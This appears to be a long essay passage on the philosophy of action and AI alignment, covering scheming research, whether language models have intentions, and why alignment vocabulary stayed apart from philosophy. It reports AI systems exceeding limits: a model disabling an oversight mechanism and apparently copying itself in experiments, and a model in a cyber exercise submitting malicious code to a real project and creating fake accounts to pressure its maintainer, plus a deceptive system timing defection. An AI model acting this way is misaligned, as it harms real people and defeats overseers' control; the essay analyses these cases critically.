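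"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange with little or no grammar. The apes may simply have learned to keep signing until they got a treat, and few of the researchers had tried to rule this out.

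Summerfield and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and find similar faults in the studies of it. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, and rarely state what would count against their hypothesis. In one well-known experiment, the experimenters told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may have been scheming, but it may also have been following its instructions. The experimenters cited the models' written reasoning as evidence that the models understood what they were doing, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that people dispute whether such text reflects the process that produces the answer.

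Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, answering critics of their work on AI and human survival, take the opposite view of the same experiments. They call the results "vivid misalignment failures" and write that a model "plotted" to copy itself. They don't address Summerfield's objections, but they could say that a model which disables oversight is dangerous whatever its state of mind. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the word "plotted", and the choice of word affects how people try to fix the problem. If the model was following an overemphatic instruction, a better instruction may be enough, whereas a model with a hidden goal of its own would need retraining.

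The counterfactual test could supply part of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. An experimenter could arrange for the model to achieve its assigned goal whether or not it disables the oversight. If the model still disables the oversight just as often, it wasn't doing so for the sake of that goal.

### Do language models have intentions?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have intentions. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes their reasoning. People reliably recognize when someone has answered a question, and by the same standards they find that language models answer questions. Answering, they argue, is something one does with beliefs and intentions, so nobody can rationally accept that a model answered while denying the beliefs and intentions that make sense of its answer. Whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT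 answered therefore also justifies saying that it intended to, even if nobody has looked inside the network.

Cappelen and Dever's argument is weakest where it moves from the everyday word to the whole set of mental states. Drivers say that a navigation system "thinks" they are on another road, but few would infer that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the comparison with a thinker soon fails for a navigation system but holds for hours with a language model. This makes their case stronger for recent models than for older ones, but they still need to show that only mental states could make the comparison hold for that long.

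Joseph Keshet, an engineer, argues the other side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). He starts from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for a state's being about something. The word is easily confused with intention, but the belief that there is a dog in the yard has intentionality although nobody intends anything by it. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If it is wrong, it has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's output, too, is about things only for the people who read it. He also argues that the model never takes an output as its own, to stand by or take back, so it commits itself to nothing and can't be morally responsible. Choosing the next word partly at random doesn't change this, because randomness doesn't make the model the author of its output.

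Keshet is right about randomness, but his argument from training is weaker, because it rests largely on the fact that models learn to predict text. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from this that models only predict text, and note that later training optimizes them for other things. Keshet also writes that models don't sample during training, but reinforcement learning scores attempts that the model has sampled. None of this shows that a model stands by what it writes, so it doesn't refute Keshet's point about commitment. Ward and colleagues could accept that point, since their definition doesn't require an agent to own its actions in that sense.

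Several philosophers in the survey hold positions between these two. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think language models represent the world but doubt that the models have stable beliefs and desires, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of a prompt. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training, so they had apparently learned to detect something else. Patrick Butlin allows that many systems built on language models are agents but doubts that most have desires, since designers specify their goals. Nuhu Osman Attah argues that a language model's architecture can support an intention to communicate, on an account of such intentions that requires less of the speaker than the usual one.

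Millière and Buckner conclude that progress requires both clearer philosophical commitments and more experiments. For intention, the two depend on each other. Levinstein and Herrmann need to probe a model's internal states, while Cappelen and Dever don't. An experiment would satisfy Keshet only if it bore on whether a model can own its actions.

### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tested models under permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.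 In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute wasn't yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

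*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

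This resembles weakness of will, which Davidson described in 1970 as acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best, all things considered. A standard example is a smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that she had better not. The evidence doesn't establish that Mythos 5 judged the attack worse overall at the time and attacked on purpose anyway. A model that recognized the harm but considered finishing the task more important would have bad priorities, not a weak will. Mythos 5 also gave its verdict in answer to a separate question. During the attacks, its written reasoning often implied that there was nobody to harm, which sounds more like making excuses than weakness of will.

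The model frequently attacked even when its answer to a direct question implied that the victims were real. The belief that they were simulated may therefore have been like Larry's wish for a soda, which made sense of his action without causing it.

Another explanation does not assume that the model acted against its own judgement. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened whatever tends to complete such exercises, while other training taught the model to answer questions about harm sensibly. The two habits could operate independently, as Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about stable beliefs would suggest. The model would then respond differently to different prompts without any inner conflict.

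That explains the gap between the answer and the attack, but it explains the fake accounts less convincingly, since they achieve nothing unless the maintainer believes they belong to other people. Researchers could apply the counterfactual test in a simulation where the maintainer accepts the code at once. If the model then creates no accounts, misleading the maintainer was a means to getting the code accepted, and by Ward's definition the model intended it. This experiment would be cleaner than the one with GPT-4, because the maintainer's acceptance would happen in the simulation instead of being announced in the prompt.

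Researchers could look for weakness of will by asking the model the question about harm mid-run, just before the attack, and seeing whether answering it changes what the model does next. They could also look for the internal state behind the answer "harmful" and check whether it is active during an attack. If it is, and strengthening it makes attacks rarer, the model has something like a judgement that it usually fails to act on. If the state is absent during attacks, there is no conflict between judgement and action to explain.

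If the model took the maintainer for a simulation, it might not have intended to deceive a real person, even if it intended to deceive. Chisholm's driver didn't intend to run over his uncle for a similar reason. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think ignorance settles whether someone is to blame. They judge a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. A model that concludes on invalid grounds that its victims are simulated is in a similar position, if a model can be blamed at all. Keshet would blame the people who built, deployed or used it.

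Anthropic's term "unsanctioned actions" doesn't require an intention to deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice doesn't depend on an intention to deceive either, and it is sensible whichever explanation is right, because a monitor that excused the behaviour on those grounds would have let the attack through.

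## What explains the separation, 2010–2026

Ward and colleagues published their definition of intention in 2024, more than twenty years after Yudkowsky began writing about supergoals. Philosophers had theories of intention throughout that time, and the designers of belief-desire-intention programs had already used one. An explanation of the separation has to cover both why the early alignment writers chose other terms and why those terms lasted after the field grew and the machines it studied changed.

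Five explanations are worth testing. Alignment researchers may have rejected philosophy on purpose, or they may have had different questions. Utility theory may have attracted them because its mathematics was ready to use. Separate institutions may have kept the two groups apart, or philosophers may not have been interested in alignment.

### Whom alignment's founding papers cite

Alignment probably borrowed little from the philosophy of action. Three founding papers that supplied much of alignment's vocabulary do not cite Anscombe, Davidson, Frankfurt, Bratman or Dennett, who are among the best-known philosophers in that field.

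| Paper | Works listed | Any of the five? | Other philosophers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2012 | 22 | No | Lewis, Michael Smith and Neil Sinhababu on motivation; Parfit; Chalmers |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | 8 | No | Lewis on decision theory; Bostrom |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | 35 | No | Bostrom |

Omohundro drew mainly on economics. In a later paper that builds on "The Basic AI Drives", he traces the theory of rational choice from von Neumann and Morgenstern to Leonard Savage and to "Anscombe and Aumann". This Anscombe is the statistician Francis Anscombe, who worked with Robert Aumann on choices with unknown probabilities. A surname search for the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would return a false match here.

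A name missing from a paper is weak evidence about what the writer has read, and writers can also pick up a philosopher's ideas secondhand. Smith's 1987 paper, which Bostrom cites, relies on the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires, which philosophers usually trace to Anscombe's shopping list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Sinhababu as a modern defender of the view that beliefs and desires are the only mental states needed to explain an action. Some philosophy of action therefore reached Bostrom indirectly. Three papers are also too few to represent a whole literature, and forum writers such as jbkjr did discuss Dennett at length.

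Still, the missing authors had written about closely related problems. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that gives up its goal when told to, and Bratman had spent years studying when an agent should stick to an intention. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system appears to optimize from what it optimizes internally, a distinction very close to the one at issue between Dennett and his critics.

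### Did alignment researchers reject philosophy?

Alignment researchers seem to have read academic philosophy selectively, favouring decision theory and the theory of motivation. The best evidence that they ignored the field is Yudkowsky's dismissal of it in 2008, but he also co-wrote the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", which cites David Lewis, and Bostrom cited philosophers freely.

Contempt for academic work doesn't seem to be why alignment researchers usually avoided academic journals and conferences either. In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the standard machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger was asking about machine learning, so the answers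 bear only indirectly on philosophy, but researchers too busy to write for a neighbouring technical field were unlikely to be reading philosophers of agency such as Anscombe.

The rejection of academic philosophy may have mattered more for people who joined the alignment community later. A student who read Yudkowsky's essays before any philosophy would have had less reason to look for Bratman's work. That could help explain why the separate vocabulary lasted, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

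### Different questions, and mathematics that suited one of them

Bostrom chose his narrow sense of "intelligence" because it was the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He regarded whether their behaviour was prudent or morally justifiable as a separate question that could also matter.

He described three ways to predict a superintelligence:

- If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they choose, one can predict that it will pursue that goal.
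- If someone makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives.
- If neither applies, one can ask which means would be useful for almost any goal.

Bostrom's paper describes three ways to predict a machine's behavior. A theory of human intention would have been most useful for predicting a machine copied from a human brain, since it might form and keep plans as people do. The paper concentrates instead on predicting behavior from the instrumental goals that most agents would share, which requires the least knowledge of how the machine thinks.

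Philosophers of action usually start with an agent and ask which of the events in its life are actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, introduces their central question with a line from Wittgenstein, who asked what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's going up. An alignment researcher starts with a machine, or only a description of one, and asks whether it is an agent and what it will do next. According to one recent philosophical discussion of intentional agents, the philosophy of agency has focused more on intentional actions than on what it takes to be an intentional agent.

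The BDI programs are a rough comparison group. Their designers were also engineers trying to build machines, yet they adopted Bratman's theory, which addressed a problem they faced: when a robot with limited time should stop thinking. The alignment writers were imagining a machine with almost unlimited time and a program that nobody had written. This suggests that the problem each group was working on mattered more than its profession. The comparison is imperfect, because Bratman worked with some of the BDI researchers in person and the alignment writers had no such colleague.

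Cohen and Levesque had published formulas for intention by 1990, so mathematics alone can't explain the choice of terms. Their formulas specify when an agent may drop a goal but don't assign a number to each action. Expected utility does, so a writer can derive what an agent would choose without knowing how its program works. For instance, Soares and colleagues could prove that their indifferent agent would accept any loss after a shutdown, however large, for any gain before it, however small. That proof requires quantities to trade off, which Cohen and Levesque's logic doesn't have.

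The alignment researchers knew that their framework was a convenient tool. It gave definite answers, but they expected to move beyond it. Soares and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a solution might require "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", though they didn't know what could replace it. They also thought it quite likely that a finished account of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had considered the philosophy of action and found it inferior.

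If ready-made mathematics was a large part of the attraction, alignment writers should have borrowed mainly from the mathematical parts of other fields, and the reference lists support this. The corrigibility paper cites Lewis for his work on decision theory. Hubinger and colleagues cite a game-theory puzzle about an absent-minded driver who can't tell which of two identical exits he has reached. They apply the same reasoning to a deceptive system that can't tell whether its training is over, and calculate that in their example it does best to stop cooperating with a probability of about 0.61. A later paper on Omohundro's drives introduces a mathematical model with the remark that the arguments had until then been "purely philosophical", evidently presenting this as a shortcoming.

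The two explanations are hard to separate. Someone who asks what almost any powerful agent would do needs a very general theory, and utility theory was the obvious one. Once they adopt it, questions it can answer look more promising than questions about plans or reasons.

Together these explanations account fairly well for the first decade, but less well for the period after about 2020, when alignment researchers were asking whether language models lie or scheme. Those are questions about intention, and engineers by then had real systems to examine. Yet researchers often avoided the word "intention", as Ward and colleagues complained, when they could have read what philosophers had written about it.

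### A field with its own training, money and readers

By then alignment had institutions that could pass on a vocabulary. A 2024 study of the field's culture describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It traces this community to effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and research on risks to human survival. It examines four ways members form and spread their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

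The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. This student could easily learn what a mesa-optimizer is without ever hearing of Bratman, even if nobody dismissed philosophy. Eight of the 35 references in Hubinger's paper are posts or pages on blogs and alignment websites, which is consistent with this account. The familiar example of the bottle cap that isn't an optimizer comes from one of them.

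Academics also kept their distance from the alignment community. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Slow academic publishing adds to the separation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Philosophy journals are generally even slower.

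Alignment research also takes place in universities. In 2026 two doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Universities were the most central institutions in it, while researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote many papers but collaborated less widely. A small group of people with more than one affiliation did much to connect the network. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

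The students chose the papers by hand, starting from works that people in the field treat as essential, and asked forum readers to check the list. One reader replied that it omitted many papers from training fellowships, which might more than double the total. The reader also suspected that universities looked central partly because the fellowships draw mentors from them. Even if the result holds, the map treats each university as a single institution, so it can't show whether a computer scientist and a philosopher on the same campus ever talk.

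The largest study of divisions in the field, released in December 2025, concerns the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research, not the one between alignment and philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It compared safety research on topics such as deception and existential risk with ethics research on present harms such as social bias. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

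The study does not measure ties between alignment and the philosophy of action. Its term "ethics" refers mostly to technical and social research on harmful systems, and its venues include no philosophy journals.

The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the relative sizes of the two groups. If they were the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to group, half of all collaborations would stay inside a group. If one group made up nine tenths of the researchers, chance alone would put the share at 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Roytburg and Miller also found that researchers on opposite sides are farther apart in the whole network of co-authors, which is better evidence of a real divide. Their result is relevant here mainly because it shows that two groups can attend the same conferences and use the same methods but still rarely collaborate, so sharing a building with philosophers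 might not have helped much.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found common ground, such as concerns about transparency and weak governance. They had to collect the safety papers largely from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety alone. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary data, and acknowledge that they also missed philosophical work in other venues. An exchange about agency would most likely have appeared in those blog posts or venues.

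Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say that when neighbouring groups coexist without engaging, one subfield may "rediscover" a concept from another without citing it. They don't count such cases, but Transformer reports a similar complaint from language-processing researchers, who say newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods.

Institutions explain why alignment's terms persisted better than they explain where the terms came from. When Yudkowsky wrote about supergoals in 2001, alignment hardly existed as a field that institutions could separate from philosophy. Bostrom wrote his 2012 paper in Oxford's philosophy faculty for a peer-reviewed academic journal, and he still described machines by their final goals.

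### Were philosophers indifferent?

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics neglected the subject. Thirteen years later, the main reference works on action were still mostly about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action (Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum 2023) has eight sections. The last is about whether animals can act intentionally, and none is about machines or alignment. The publisher's description of *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* lists twenty topics, including games, disability and aesthetics, but not artificial agents.

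Section headings and a publisher's description can't rule out a mention of machines somewhere in the text. The two works also aren't fully independent evidence, since Luca Ferrero edited the handbook and edits the encyclopedia's section on the philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, however, have a separate entry on agency that lists artificial agency among its topics and allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still have genuine agency. So philosophers hadn't excluded machines from the subject, but someone learning the theory of action from the standard entry would have had little reason to think of them.

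Some philosophers have been openly hostile. In December 2025 the philosophy news blog Daily Nous drew attention to a leaked document that Anthropic had used to shape the character of Claude Opus 4.5. The comment with the most votes said that the whole thing was pointless because AI systems aren't agents, and told people to stop repeating "tech bro talking points". Chappell (2025), in *How political blinders hinder thought*, replied that many philosophers had shown a striking lack of curiosity about AI, which he blamed on political tribalism.

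Chappell denied that the comment's conclusion follows. He argued that a model's outputs vary a great deal and its developers can influence them, so it makes sense to ask how developers could improve them. That question doesn't require the model to be an agent in any demanding sense. He thought Dennett's intentional stance supplies enough agency for anyone who insists on it.

Another commenter objected that philosophers were curious, but about less profitable questions, such as how AI affects the environment. Chappell answered that whether a question is interesting has nothing to do with whether it is profitable. He added that alignment can cost a company money. Many users like a chatbot that flatters them, and a developer who trains this out may lose some of their attention.

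Chappell is right about the inference. His diagnosis is less secure, because it rests on one blog comment thread, and the commenters aren't a representative sample of the profession. The popular comment may also have come from a philosophical use of "agent". Someone who reserves the word for beings that act for reasons can sincerely believe there is nothing to discuss, without noticing that engineers use it differently. Chappell's appeal to Dennett also settles less than he suggests. It is enough to start the discussion, but as Shah had pointed out, it doesn't show whether a system will keep pursuing the same goal in a new situation.

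Philosophers' indifference to alignment writing probably delayed corrections to it. Thornley traced the mistake about coherence theorems to a 2007 paper, but his essay didn't appear until February 2023, by which time philosophers were being paid to examine such arguments. Indifference can't explain why alignment writers chose utility functions around 2000, since few philosophers had heard of those writers then.

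### How philosophers came in

The money for philosophers to work on alignment came from the alignment community. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for a philosophy fellowship. The grant also covered a workshop on a technical topic and competition prizes, so the fellowship cost less than the full amount. One reason the center gave for wanting philosophers was that the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined".

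According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen papers. They also received $50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers and started a special issue on AI safety in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who founded the center. Guest speakers included well-known philosophers such as Peter Railton, L. A. Paul and Lara Buchak, and alignment researchers such as Shah.

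The fellows were supposed to begin by finding where existing work on AI safety was unclear and then apply philosophical methods to it. They therefore started from alignment's own concepts, as in the papers titled "The Shutdown Problem", "Instrumental Convergence?" and "Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI". This was a sensible way to be useful quickly, but it meant that philosophers entered the subject by learning its vocabulary and had less occasion to ask whether "intention" or "practical knowledge" might describe a problem better.

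Philosophers have since built institutions of their own. Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller founded the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In its first editorial, Löhr describes new professorships, research centres and degree programmes, and says the topic is no longer niche. As a founder, he has some reason to be optimistic, but the journal does fill a gap, since older journals covered either more than AI or more than philosophy. It covers topics from ethics to the philosophy of mind and language. Löhr doesn't mention the philosophy of action, although nothing in the editorial would exclude such work.

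The first issue opened with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument about human extinction, followed by four replies. Other papers debated whether a language model's words refer to anything. Steffen Koch argued that they can, because the model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training texts. Mitchell Green answered with a theory based on J. L. Austin's account of speech as a kind of act, which is about as close as the issue came to the theory of action. Dina Babushkina's paper on responsibility asked what reasons people have to believe an AI system's output, instead of whether the system is an agent.

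AI companies then began hiring enough philosophers to make the news. Google DeepMind advertised a job titled "Philosopher" in April 2026, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of" philosophers. Steinbauer (2026), in *Philosophy Now*'s *News* column, called philosophy an unlikely beneficiary of the AI boom. The scale of the hiring remains unclear. Benjamin Sutherland, who covered it for *The Economist*, said in NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he couldn't get good numbers.

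Sutherland thought the philosophers held fairly senior positions, and some have certainly shaped how models behave. According to Moneywise, at least two, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, helped write Claude's constitution. But public discussion of the philosophers' work is nearly all about ethics. Sutherland contrasted models that follow firm rules with models that weigh consequences, and predicted that the law would favour rules, because it forbids an act "no matter what your intent is". This describes criminal law poorly, since intent can make the difference between murder and manslaughter. It also leaves out the part of philosophy that would help a court or company decide what a system had intended.

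AI companies' hiring of philosophers has created a new source of distance. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes academics' worry that companies employ philosophers to look responsible, a practice known as ethics-washing. Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called this "a big risk". The suspicion is reasonable when a company cites its philosophers as proof of its good intentions, but it is no reason to avoid the questions they work on, just as the drug industry's motives are no reason to avoid pharmacology.

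### Have the terms converged?

Some researchers now work across both fields, but the vocabulary has been slower to change. Kasirzadeh holds a post in both a philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon, and Chai and Railton wrote their account of agency together. The meaning of "corrigibility" has hardly changed in the meantime. In January, Nayebi (2026) presented a paper at a machine ethics workshop, where one might expect philosophical definitions, but defined the term by paraphrasing five conditions from the 2015 paper. Philosophers such as Thornley and Goldstein use it in much the same way.

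Research on AI deception has borrowed the term "intention" from philosophy but changed its meaning. Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out the self-knowledge that Anscombe considered essential. This is a kind of convergence, because philosophers can now say exactly what the formal definition omits, and engineers can ask whether the omission affects a test. "Agent" still has several meanings, and the recent accounts that grade systems along several dimensions disagree on which dimensions to use.

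So far, philosophers have adopted more of alignment's vocabulary than alignment researchers have adopted from the philosophy of action. This is roughly to be expected, given that alignment's funders pay for much of the exchange and philosophers are invited to clarify concepts already in use. Company hiring is unlikely to change this while most of the jobs are about ethics. If the encyclopedia's entry on action added a section on machines, next to the one on animals, that would be better evidence that the philosophy of action itself had changed.
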